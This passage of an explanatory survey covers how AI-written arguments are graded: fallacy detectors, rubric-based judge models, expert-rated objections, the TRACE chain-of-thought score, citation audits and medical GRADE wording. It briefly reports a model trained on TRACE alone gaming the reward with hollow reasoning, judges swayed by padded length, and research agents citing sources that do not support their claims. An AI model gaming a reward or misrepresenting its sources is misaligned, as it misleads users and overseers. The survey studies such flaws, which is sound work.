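The count also depends on GPT-4's judgment. To check it, Mouchel and colleagues asked annotators whether they agreed with GPT-4's verdicts. The majority agreed in 95.5% of cases, but people who see a verdict first may accept it without looking for fallacies themselves.

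The reported agreement between the annotators, 0.64, is also weaker than it looks. It is a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50% for a choice between two answers, so a score of 0.64 means that pairs of annotators gave the same answer 82% of the time. But the majority sided with GPT-4 so often that roughly 87% to 90% of all answers must have been "agree". At that rate, chance agreement is 77% to 81%, and an ordinary kappa would be only 0.04 to 0.23. Annotators rarely objected to GPT-4's verdicts, and when one did, the others usually still agreed with GPT-4.

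In a separate check, Mouchel and colleagues classified 200 arguments themselves. When they labelled an argument false causality, GPT-4 often labelled it faulty generalisation. The speed-camera answer could easily get either label, so the total number of fallacies is probably more reliable than the count for each type.

### What a detector's flags are worth

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose 5% of passages are fallacious, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 passages, it flags 40 of the 50 fallacious ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are right.

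The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of passages that are fallacious, s is the share of fallacies the detector catches, and f is the share of sound passages it flags. If half the passages were fallacious, as in many test sets, 89% of the same detector's flags would be right.

The best fallacy detector in the Touché competition caught 78% of fallacies and wrongly flagged 17% of sound arguments. If 5% of arguments were fallacious, only about 20% of its flags would be right. For 80% of flags to be right with the same 5% of arguments fallacious, a detector that catches 80% of fallacies could wrongly flag only about 1% of sound arguments.

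A detector with many wrong flags could still be useful for counting, because one can correct the total. If q is the share of passages it flags, the true share of fallacies is:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the first example, the detector flags 13.5% of passages, and the formula gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 5%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If f were actually 8%, the same flag rate would imply that 7.6% of passages were fallacious, and if f were 12%, it would imply 2.2%.

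The results of Singh and colleagues suggest that f can vary by much more than that, depending on what kinds of sound argument a model writes. Suppose two models never commit a fallacy, but half of one model's arguments use schemes such as appeals to experts, always correctly. At the rates for the CoCoLoFa classifier, 38% of that model's arguments would be flagged, compared with 17% of the other's, so it would seem to argue worse. A study that compares models by their fallacy rates therefore needs to measure the detector's false alarms separately for each model by having people check a sample of the arguments it flags and a sample of those it passes.

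### Do fallacy labels fit real arguments?

*The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Maarten Boudry, Fabio Paglieri and Massimo Pigliucci, 2015) argues that the problem lies with the fallacy labels themselves. According to the paper, a strict definition of a fallacy describes clearly bad reasoning that hardly anyone uses, while a definition loose enough to fit what people actually say also covers many good arguments.

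On a strict definition of *post hoc*, for example, someone commits the fallacy by claiming that whenever one thing follows another, the first must have caused the second. The speed-camera answer makes no such claim, and few real arguments do. On a loose definition, someone commits it by treating the order of events as evidence of a cause, which is often sensible. If a car starts to rattle just after a garage has replaced the exhaust, the driver has good reason to suspect the exhaust.

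MAFALDA defines fallacies about as loosely as possible, counting any argument whose premises don't entail its conclusion. Taken literally, this definition includes even the strong argument about the punctual bus. The annotators evidently didn't apply it literally, or they would have had to label nearly every argument they read. The CoCoLoFa classifier applies each label to both good and bad uses of the same scheme, much as the dilemma predicts.

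Walton, one of several theorists to reply, defines a fallacy as a use of an argument scheme that fails one of the scheme's critical questions but still looks like a good argument of its kind. The driver's suspicion is reasonable as long as nothing else explains the rattle. The speed-camera answer is fallacious because crashes fell just as much in towns without cameras. This definition avoids both halves of the dilemma, but a grader can no longer identify a fallacy from its form. To judge the speed-camera answer, the grader has to know what happened to crashes in other towns.

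The pragma-dialectical school of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst defines a fallacy as a move that breaks a rule for settling a disagreement reasonably. One rule is that people must defend their claims when challenged. A circular argument is therefore a fallacy even though it is valid, because repeating a claim doesn't defend it. This rule is harder to apply to a chatbot's single answer, because nobody has challenged the claim yet and the grader has to imagine what the user might object to.

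In Hahn and Oaksford's Bayesian view, a fallacy is a very weak argument of a familiar type. Weakness is a matter of degree, so the number of fallacies a grader counts depends on the threshold they choose. Suppose three *post hoc* arguments have likelihood ratios of 1.1, 2 and 4.5. A grader who calls anything below 1.5 a fallacy will count one, and a grader who sets the threshold at 3 will count two.

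On all three replies, a fallacy's name is less informative than the reason for applying it. The resident learns from "*post hoc*" only that the speed-camera answer relies on timing, which is also true of the driver's reasonable suspicion. The actual fault is that the answer doesn't check whether crashes also fell in towns without cameras, and another grader can confirm this by looking up the figures.

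## How do rubrics and judge models score whole arguments?

A rubric can include questions about why a particular argument is weak, which a fallacy's name leaves out. For the speed-camera answer, one question might be whether it compares the town with similar towns. A person or a judge model reads the whole argument and answers the questions, without splitting the text into claims or translating it into logic. The hard part is showing that the scores reflect the argument's quality, because there is usually no answer key for quality.

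### Eight criteria for a research report

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to compare the long reports that models write from web sources. Its eight criteria assess whether a reader can trace, understand and verify a report's reasoning.

| Criterion | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Task alignment and claim clarity | Does the report take a clear position on the question? |
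| Global coherence | Does every section contribute to that position? |
| Internal consistency | Do definitions, premises and figures agree throughout? |
| Concept introduction and transition | Does the report explain new ideas before using them? |
| Local coherence | Does each passage build on the one before it? |
| Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Do specific, relevant facts support the main claims? |
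| Warrants and causal reasoning | Does the report explain how its evidence leads to its conclusions? |
| Qualifiers and counterpoints | Does it state limits, doubts and likely alternatives? |

The last three criteria draw on Toulmin's model and come closest to testing an inferential step. One report in the collection, on the market for devices that break open cells, says that growth in the biomedical industry has raised demand. The warrant is missing because the report doesn't say which kinds of laboratory work need more of the devices, or why. Another report gives each of China's social classes a share of all households, and the shares add up to more than 100%.

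The speed-camera answer would score badly on warrants and on counterpoints. But ReportLogic leaves factual accuracy to other tests by design, so a report containing a made-up favourable comparison with other towns could score well on both.

How much evidence is enough depends on the question, so Zhao and colleagues also use a specific rubric for each pair of reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the question and both reports, then writes a guiding question for each criterion, points to the passages to inspect, and gives examples of good and bad treatment. For a question about remote work and mentoring junior staff, "Are technical terms explained?" might become a question about whether the report defines "proximity bias" before using it to explain promotions. Three trained annotators then choose the better report or declare a tie, and the majority decides.

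### Do the rubrics steer the raters?

Zhao and colleagues had three annotators judge a sample of 200 pairs with no rubric, with the general definitions of the eight criteria, and with the specific rubrics.

| Rubric | Average agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 0.37 |
| General | 78.7% | 0.67 |
| Specific | 81.7% | 0.71 |

Kappa nearly doubled, from 0.37 to 0.67, although raw agreement rose by less than 12 percentage points. The formula for kappa implies that chance agreement was about 53% without a rubric and 36% with the general one, so annotators evidently spread their verdicts more evenly across the three options when they had a rubric. With that same spread but no rubric, 70.1% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.54. More than half of the rise in kappa therefore comes from the more even spread of verdicts, and the rest from annotators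 agreeing more often.

The specific rubrics could also raise agreement by steering the annotators. Three people who look for the same flaw in the same passage will tend to agree, whether or not it is the most important flaw. But steering by Claude can't explain most of the improvement, because most of it came with the general rubric, which is the same for every pair. On warrants and causal reasoning, kappa was 0.73 with either rubric.

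Still, kappa can't reveal an error that all three annotators share, and a one-sided rubric could cause such an error. Before using each specific rubric, the annotators checked whether it was clear and matched its criterion, but not whether it favoured one of the reports. A better test would be to have several people or models write separate rubrics for the same pair of reports. If the majority verdict often changed with the rubric, the rubric's author would have too much influence over the result.

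Agreement was lowest on internal consistency, with a kappa of 0.35 for the general rubric and 0.42 for the specific one. This is surprising, because contradictory figures are among the easiest flaws to prove. Annotators may have overlooked contradictions between distant passages. There may also have been few reports with contradictions, which would lower kappa even if raw agreement was high.

### A trained judge

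Human grading of long reports is slow, so Zhao and colleagues trained an open model, LogicJudge, to do it. They had OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of reports, and kept only the roughly 30,000 pairs on which all three models gave the same verdict whichever report came first. They trained LogicJudge on these verdicts and used the human verdicts only to test it.

In the test, a judge had to match the human verdict twice, once with the reports in each order. Where people preferred one report, a judge picking at random would succeed 25% of the time.

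| Source of the questions | Pairs | LogicJudge | Best other single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing research benchmarks | 102 | 74.5% | 73.5% (Qwen3-Max) |
| Zhihu, a Chinese question site | 1,170 | 75.0% | 74.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Quora, an English question site | 300 | 73.0% | 70.3% (GPT-5) |

LogicJudge's lead is small, only a single pair on the first set. Its main advantage is that it did about equally well on all three sets, while some models did well on one and badly on another. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help the other judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74% to 42% on the Zhihu questions when its "thinking" mode was turned on.

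Judge models agreed with people most often when the models had the specific rubrics. The people had used the same rubrics, so this agreement supports the rubrics less than it seems to. If a rubric steered both the people and the judge towards the wrong report, their agreement would still rise.

Zhao and colleagues then used LogicJudge to rank reports by 16 models. On the Quora questions, the top three were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5, the same models whose verdicts were used to train LogicJudge. All three were strong models at the time, so they may well have written the best reports. But the training may also have biased LogicJudge toward the kind of report they write, and ruling that out would require a ranking by people.

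### Planted defects and surface changes

A judge can match people on most pairs and still miss particular kinds of flaw. To look for such blind spots, Zhao and colleagues altered 300 reports and asked judges to compare each altered version with its original. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the changes, and two people checked them. There were two kinds of test:

- **Planted defects:** The new version is worse on one criterion only. For example, it leaves out the warrant in a causal argument. A good judge should prefer the original on that criterion.
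- **Surface changes:** The new version makes the same argument but looks different. It might repeat itself, add headings, label existing statements as "evidence", spell out "because" and "therefore", or add cautious phrases. A good judge should not prefer it.

DeepSeek-V3 missed planted defects on almost every criterion. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was unusually likely to overlook missing warrants and broken links between passages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3 fills such gaps itself and then judges the repaired argument. A judge that did this with the speed-camera answer might assume that crashes hadn't fallen elsewhere, and pass the answer.

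This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by checking whether o3's written reasons include premises that the report never states. When o3 did detect a defect, it was better than the other judges at lowering only the score for the affected criterion. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 tended to lower several scores at once, as if all the scores were based on one overall impression.

Extra length was the surface change that misled judges most consistently, and added caution misled them least. LogicJudge resisted most of the changes, but it also tended to favour longer versions. It had trouble with broken links between sentences, which often come from a slight shift in meaning rather than an error in any one sentence.

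### Rating objections instead of conclusions

Experts often disagree about the right conclusion in philosophy, which makes it hard to grade an argument by its conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by rating objections. Its dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), pairs short texts that defend a position with objections to them, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety.

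For example, utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. People who disagree about whether it is true can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of wellbeing is irrelevant to a version that covers only finite cases. The same objection could be a good one against a version without that limit, so the position text matters.

By August 2026, LMCA had 560 positions and 1,461 objections. Experts rate each objection from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

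- **Centrality:** how important the point under attack is to the position.
- **Strength:** how far the attack on that point succeeds.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the objection says is true.
- **Clarity:** how clear its meaning is after careful reading.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it has nothing to do with criticising the position.
- **Single issue:** how far it keeps to one point.
- **Overall:** how good it is as a whole.

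One position text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Two objections reject the argument, but only the second gives a good reason. The first is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The second is that premise 2 contains the hidden "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The experts gave the second objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

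Claude Opus 4, an older model, gave the bad objection an overall rating of 0.9. Cooper and colleagues measure the size of such a mistake with this formula, which they use whenever the person found the objection reasonably clear:

error = 0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|

Here Δ is the difference between the model's rating and the person's. The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often can't tell a strong attack on a minor point from a weak attack on a major one. Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness, while Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave 0 for both. They agreed on the other four scales. The error is therefore 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, where 1 is the worst possible.

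LMCA's published scores are simpler. As Epoch AI explains, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100.

The dataset can also test how well a model argues. One model writes a new objection to a position, and a second model rates it, using the existing objections and their human ratings as examples. Cooper and colleagues report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, but their index doesn't yet include scores for this skill.

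### Noise and the main rater

A perfect judge of objections would not score 100 on LMCA, because the human ratings contain noise. An expert might give the same objection 0.4 one day and 0.5 the next, and no judge can predict the difference. If each rating is the objection's true quality plus a random error, the limit is:

highest expected correlation = √(variance of true quality / variance of ratings)

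Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that the highest realistic score is about 85. Since 0.85² is about 0.72, this would mean that 72% of the variation in the ratings reflects the objections' quality and the rest is noise.

To measure agreement, four to six experts independently rated a sample of 52 objections and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. The experts' average errors, measured against the final average rating, ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had an error of 0.169.

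Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views on how much detail an objection needs, and discussion resolved all but three. In one case, experts who disagreed about whether an objection's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the objection was. This is encouraging because the method depends on people being able to judge an objection's strength separately from whether its conclusion is correct.

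However, LMCA relies heavily on one person, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. The dataset has 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 objections, or 46%, can have a second rater. On the shared sample, the average error of Cooper's ratings against the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077 after she checked her work. A model that disagrees with an unchecked rating may therefore be right.

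Cooper also rechecked the ratings where she and the strongest judge models disagreed most. This helps catch slips, but not any mistakes that she and the models share, so it could make the models look slightly better than they are. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), other researchers used part of LMCA to compare models with a single reference rater, which makes that rater's judgment matter even more.

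More raters from the same circle would reduce random error but might share the same assumptions, so ratings by philosophers outside the project would be a better check. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. They also warn that the model-written objections are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. A judge could therefore get part of its score by recognising the style of a good objection.

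### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two other tests in their Conceptual Reasoning Index:

index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

ACCoRD tests for consistent beliefs and preferences. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice decision theory questions about situations such as facing someone who can predict your choice or dealing with a copy of yourself. If the highest realistic scores are 85, 100 and 100, the highest realistic index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

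On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 ± 2.1. The best models' scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so that test has little room left to separate the best models. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start reaching its limit about a year later. Anthropic collaborated on the index and makes its top-scoring model, which is another reason to want independent raters.

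### Scoring the parts of an argument

Human ratings are expensive, so Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, try to score a model's chain of thought without them. Their method looks at the kinds of sentences that the chain contains and the order they come in. It has three steps:

1. A small classifier labels each sentence with one or more of Toulmin's six parts, such as claim, evidence or warrant. Two further labels cover checking one's progress ("Wait, I need to be more careful") and evaluating a step. Some sentences get no label.
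2. A program compares each sentence's labels with a list of allowed combinations, such as a claim alone or evidence with a warrant. A perfect match scores 1. Otherwise, the score is the number of labels in common divided by the number of different labels in the two sets, using the closest allowed combination.
3. The program counts good transitions between sentences, such as from evidence to a claim, and bad ones, such as from one expression of doubt to another.

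The final score is:

TRACE = 0.7V + 0.3C  
C = ½ × ((G − B) / N + 1)

V is the average score from step 2, G and B are the numbers of good and bad transitions, and N is the total number of transitions.

The speed-camera argument could get the maximum TRACE score. Suppose it reads: "Crashes fell from 200 to 150 after the town installed cameras. The cameras therefore prevented crashes." If the classifier labels the first sentence as evidence and the second as a claim, V is 1, the only transition is a good one, and TRACE is 1.

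A better answer would keep the first sentence but continue: "Crashes fell just as much in towns without cameras. The cameras may therefore have made no difference." Suppose the classifier labels the first of these new sentences a rebuttal and the second a qualified claim. A rebuttal alone isn't on the allowed list, so it scores 0, while the qualified claim scores 0.5. V is then (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.5, so TRACE can't exceed 0.65. Kim and Yang designed the method for chains with dozens of sentences, where the same rules apply. TRACE penalises caution that Toulmin treats as part of a careful argument and that ReportLogic rewards.

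The labels are also unreliable for warrants, where they matter most. On 400 sentences labelled by people, the classifier's average F1 score was 0.67. It scored highest on qualifiers, at 0.82, because words such as "perhaps" make them easy to identify, and lowest on warrants, at 0.55.

### What a correlation with accuracy can show

Kim and Yang tested TRACE by comparing its scores with the models' accuracy. They ran seven models on 39 sets of questions with known answers and calculated each model's average TRACE score and accuracy on each set. Across the 273 pairs of averages, the correlation was 0.74.

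Part of this correlation comes from how they built the score. They tried many ways of classifying transitions as good or bad and chose the one whose scores correlated best with accuracy.

Question difficulty may explain more of the correlation. Models tend to hesitate on hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so a score that penalises hesitation will correlate with accuracy even if it measures reasoning poorly. The correlation was at least 0.78 within each model, but those figures still come from comparing easy question sets with hard ones. On the same maths competition questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 92% right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 32%, but their TRACE scores were 0.581 and 0.582.

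TRACE did help train a small model on school maths problems. A reward for correct answers and longer reasoning raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 77.9%, and adding TRACE to the reward raised it to 84.7%. On science questions it wasn't trained on, the model's accuracy was 55.8% before training, 57.9% after training without TRACE and 59.9% after training with it.

When Kim and Yang used TRACE as the only reward, the model's reasoning shrank to a claim with minimal evidence and no hedging, much like the speed-camera answer. When they also rewarded length, but still not correct answers, the model wrote well-structured but irrelevant reasoning. TRACE seems useful as a supplementary reward where answers can be checked, but it is unsafe as the only reward where they can't.

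Validating TRACE against accuracy also limits what TRACE can reveal. If the two correlated perfectly, TRACE would be redundant. It can add information only where it disagrees with accuracy, but this validation counts every disagreement as an error. Kim and Yang likewise call a high score with a wrong answer a false positive, even when the model reasoned validly from a false premise. In that case, TRACE may have scored the reasoning correctly.

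To find out, people would have to rate the reasoning without knowing whether the answer was right. The most useful cases would be wrong answers with high TRACE scores and right answers with low ones. If people's ratings agreed with TRACE in those cases, TRACE would be measuring something that accuracy misses.

### Ranking arguments by comparing pairs

Rating scales have the drawback that one rater's 4 may be another's 3. An alternative is to ask which of two arguments is better and turn many such choices into a ranking. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength, γ (gamma):

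P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

Suppose readers prefer argument A to B two times in three, and B to C three times in four. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit these results, since 6/(6+3) is two-thirds and 3/(3+1) is three-quarters. The model then predicts that A will beat C in 6/(6+1), or about 86%, of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them. Researchers can therefore rank a large collection of arguments without judging every pair.

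The strengths are only relative. Values of 60, 30 and 10 would give the same predictions, and A could come first even if all three arguments were bad.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* tests whether judge models can reproduce a human ranking made in this way. The data include 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics and 13,952 comparisons, about a third of the possible pairs within topics. Twelve open models chose the argument with better logical, rhetorical or dialectical quality, or declared a tie. The Bradley-Terry calculation counted each tie as one win for each side.

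Llama 70B agreed most closely with people, with a kappa of 0.49 on individual choices. Its strength scores correlated with the human ones at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure. Over three runs, the models gave different labels in at most 7.75% of cases, so random variation explains little of their disagreement with people.

These results are hard to interpret because only one crowdworker judged each pair. If two people would often disagree about a pair, a kappa of 0.49 might be close to the best possible. LMCA's shared sample gives an idea of that limit, but this collection has no such sample. The 12 models are also far from the strongest available in late 2026.

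### Scores, choices and checklists

A checklist replaces one broad judgment with several yes-or-no questions. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, use one to grade short explanations of why someone chose a particular answer. The rater works through three levels:

1. Does the explanation state a choice and a reason, and is it concise, coherent and well written?
2. Does it give evidence, and is the evidence plausible?
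3. Does it use qualifiers or appeals to emotion, and is its position clear?

The rater stops when an explanation lacks a required part or quality. The rater therefore marks a long-winded explanation as bad before looking at its evidence, even if that evidence is excellent. This matters because lack of conciseness was the most common fault in the models' explanations.

Agreement between two human raters was high, at 0.86 to 0.88 on a measure designed for these levels, but this measure isn't directly comparable with kappa. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues say that their checklist doesn't directly assess the quality of the reasoning. The speed-camera answer would probably pass because it is concise, gives plausible evidence and takes a clear position.

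The three formats are good for different things.

| Format | What it can diagnose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | Whether an argument meets a fixed standard | Where the fault lies, unless there are separate scores for different qualities |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two arguments is better | Whether either is good enough |
| Checklist | Which listed requirement an argument fails | Any fault that isn't on the list, and how serious each fault is |

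ReportLogic combines pairwise choices with a checklist, so it can show why one report is better than another. But if both reports credited the cameras merely because crashes fell afterwards, the clearer one could still win. To help the resident, a judge should also assess whether the winning report's evidence is strong enough to support its conclusion.

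## How can standards of evidence be scored?

A standard of evidence is the amount and kind of evidence that a writer needs before stating a conclusion with a given confidence. No single test measures whether an answer meets one, but a grader can ask four narrower questions:

- Does the cited source support the sentence?
- Is the wording stronger than the evidence allows?
- Does the model's stated confidence match how often it is right?
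- Does the answer include the evidence against its conclusion?

### Does the source support the sentence?

Many AI products now search the web and cite what they find. AI search engines give short answers, while research agents run many searches and write long reports. Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited nine such products in August 2025, using 168 questions from a debate website and 135 from experts in various fields. A judge model, GPT-5, split each answer into statements and compared them with every source the product listed. Two of the measures were:

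unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

If a statement cites the wrong page but another page on the list supports it, the statement counts as supported and the citation as inaccurate.

| Product | Sources per answer | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
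|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 13.5 | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com's research agent | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity's research agent | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in one place. The longer reports from You.com and Perplexity did worse than the same companies' ordinary search engines, which left 23% to 47% of their statements unsupported. Listing more sources didn't reliably help either.

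The highest rates are doubtful. Only about seven of the 30 statements in an average Perplexity report counted as relevant, and if 97.5% of those lacked support, most reports would contain no supported relevant statement. Yet the other figures imply three or four accurate citations per report. Most of these would have to belong to statements classed as irrelevant, which suggests that the judge classed too many statements that way. The judge's verdicts on source support also correlated at only 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 examples, and the judge, GPT-5, was grading its own company's products along with the others.

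A citation can also support only part of a sentence. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, includes an audit of 4,649 citations that three open models made to real papers or trials. A judge model classified 37.4% of the citations as supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting part of it, and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second judge classified 10.6% as pointing to the wrong paper. By the first judge's ratings, the models' citation accuracy was 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support counts too.

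Other audits have produced higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which OpenAI's research agent scored 78% and Claude with search scored 94%. On another, based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These figures come from different questions and scoring rules, so they don't show whether citations are improving.

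Sometimes the cited source doesn't exist. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro that cited a dead link for a claim about counting bus passengers on video. A program can catch such errors by trying the link, but checking whether a page supports a claim requires reading the page. When several agents share the work, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) samples sentences from each agent's output to find where the mistakes start. That could help developers, because finding the wrong page and misreporting the right one require different fixes.

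An argument can be bad even when its sources support every claim. Suppose the speed-camera answer cites the town's records for its figures and a council press release for its conclusion that the cameras prevented crashes. Both citations could be accurate. But if the council based its conclusion on the same before-and-after figures, citing the press release adds no evidence.

### Is the wording too strong?

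A summary can cite the right study and still claim more than the study did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

- **Dropping the quantity or the group.** "Crashes fell by 25% in one town with cameras" becomes "speed cameras reduce crashes".
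- **Changing the past tense to the present.** A study found that drinking coffee "did not" lead to significantly more extra heartbeats, and a summary reported that it "does not".
- **Turning a finding into advice.** "Crashes fell after the town installed cameras" becomes "towns should install cameras".

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained at least one such broad conclusion. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

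| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

(The originals are the same in both columns.) Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Across all the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared two GPT models' and DeepSeek's summaries of full articles with expert summaries written for a medical journal's news service. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the models. The experts were writing for other doctors, so a comparison with press releases might have made the models look better.

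People applied these criteria consistently, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95. That is much higher than the usual agreement about fallacies, probably because tense and missing quantities are visible in the wording. But the criteria don't show whether a broad claim is justified. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is in the present tense and has no quantity, yet the evidence for it is overwhelming. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as their baseline and did not assess whether that text's conclusions were justified.

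That baseline may be too generous. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open model from OpenAI rate how strongly papers state their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A summary could therefore match the abstract and still make the result sound stronger than it is in the discussion.

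*RIGOURATE* (2026) instead scores how far the wording of a paper's claims goes beyond its evidence. It takes a claim from the abstract or introduction and compares it with relevant evidence retrieved from the rest of the paper. This would catch an overstated abstract, but not a weakness the paper doesn't reveal. For example, a paper on the town's cameras could still pass if it left out the neighbouring towns.

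Simple rules can also catch some overclaims. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that writes medical reviews, scans its drafts for 12 patterns. One is a causal verb in a sentence about data from a non-randomised study, where chance did not decide who received the treatment. Others include long-term conclusions from a short follow-up and claims about people the study didn't cover. The first rule would flag "the cameras prevented crashes" without any information about the neighbouring towns. But it suits a report of one study better than a conclusion drawn from many. The example *meta-pipe* gives of a faulty sentence is that smoking caused increased mortality, which many non-randomised studies together support.

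No one seems to have directly replicated the overgeneralisation study on newer models, so its rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Related work suggests that judge models may share the problem and reward the overclaiming they are supposed to penalise. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions without quantities more highly than laypeople or experts did. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026), five models reviewed papers with altered claims of novelty. Assertive wording generally raised the papers' scores and cautious wording lowered them, although the evidence was the same.

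### How medicine grades evidence

Medicine has the best-known system for matching wording to evidence. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) rates the certainty of all the evidence on a question as high, moderate, low or very low. According to *Core GRADE 4*, one of a series of 2025 articles in the *BMJ*, evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then consider lowering the rating for five kinds of problem, which the protocol for *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings* defines. Applied to speed cameras, they might look like this:

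- **Risk of bias:** The study's design distorts the result, for example because it has no comparison towns.
- **Imprecision:** There are too few crashes to estimate the effect well.
- **Inconsistency:** Studies of different towns disagree, and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** The studies are about motorways, but the question is about town streets.
- **Publication bias:** Councils publish their results only when crashes have fallen.

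Reviewers can also raise a rating, for example when the effect is very large. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* explains that the final rating determines the wording.

| Certainty | Wording for speed cameras |
|---|---|
| High | Cameras reduce crashes |
| Moderate | Cameras probably reduce crashes |
| Low | Cameras may reduce crashes |
| Very low | The effect of cameras on crashes is very uncertain |

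Nobody chose the town at random, so its figures start as low-certainty evidence, and the lack of a comparison lowers them to very low. "The cameras prevented crashes" is wording for high certainty, three levels above what the evidence supports. A grader could score an answer by that gap. An answer that said the cameras "may" have helped would be only one level too strong.

To do this automatically, a program has to rate the evidence as well as the wording. In *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025), a purpose-built tool rated the evidence in 115 reviews of randomised trials from the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews. It agreed with the human rating in 63.2% of cases (kappa 0.44). Its accuracy was 97% for imprecision and 73% for risk of bias, but it judged imprecision by the number of participants, which is much easier than deciding whether a result is precise enough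 for a particular decision.

*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review from October 2026, reports that another system, EvidenceGRADEr, had an F1 score of 0.74 overall and 0.78 for risk of bias, but only 0.31 for inconsistency. General chatbots can also do part of this work. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, the model agreed with human reviewers about a trial's overall risk of bias more often than some pairs of reviewers agree with each other, but less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time. Newer models may well do better.

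The human ratings depend partly on judgment. According to an answer on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* site, they should reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts" (overall impressions). Two careful teams could therefore rate the same evidence differently without either making a mistake, and a program can't be expected to match both.

Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, lists choices that a person still has to make, including how large an effect must be to matter for each outcome. Guyatt, who helped develop GRADE, expects AI to speed up the ratings but not take them over. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled GRADE*, describe GRADErater, an official tool from the GRADE working group that applies explicit decision rules under human oversight. The group is still evaluating the first version.

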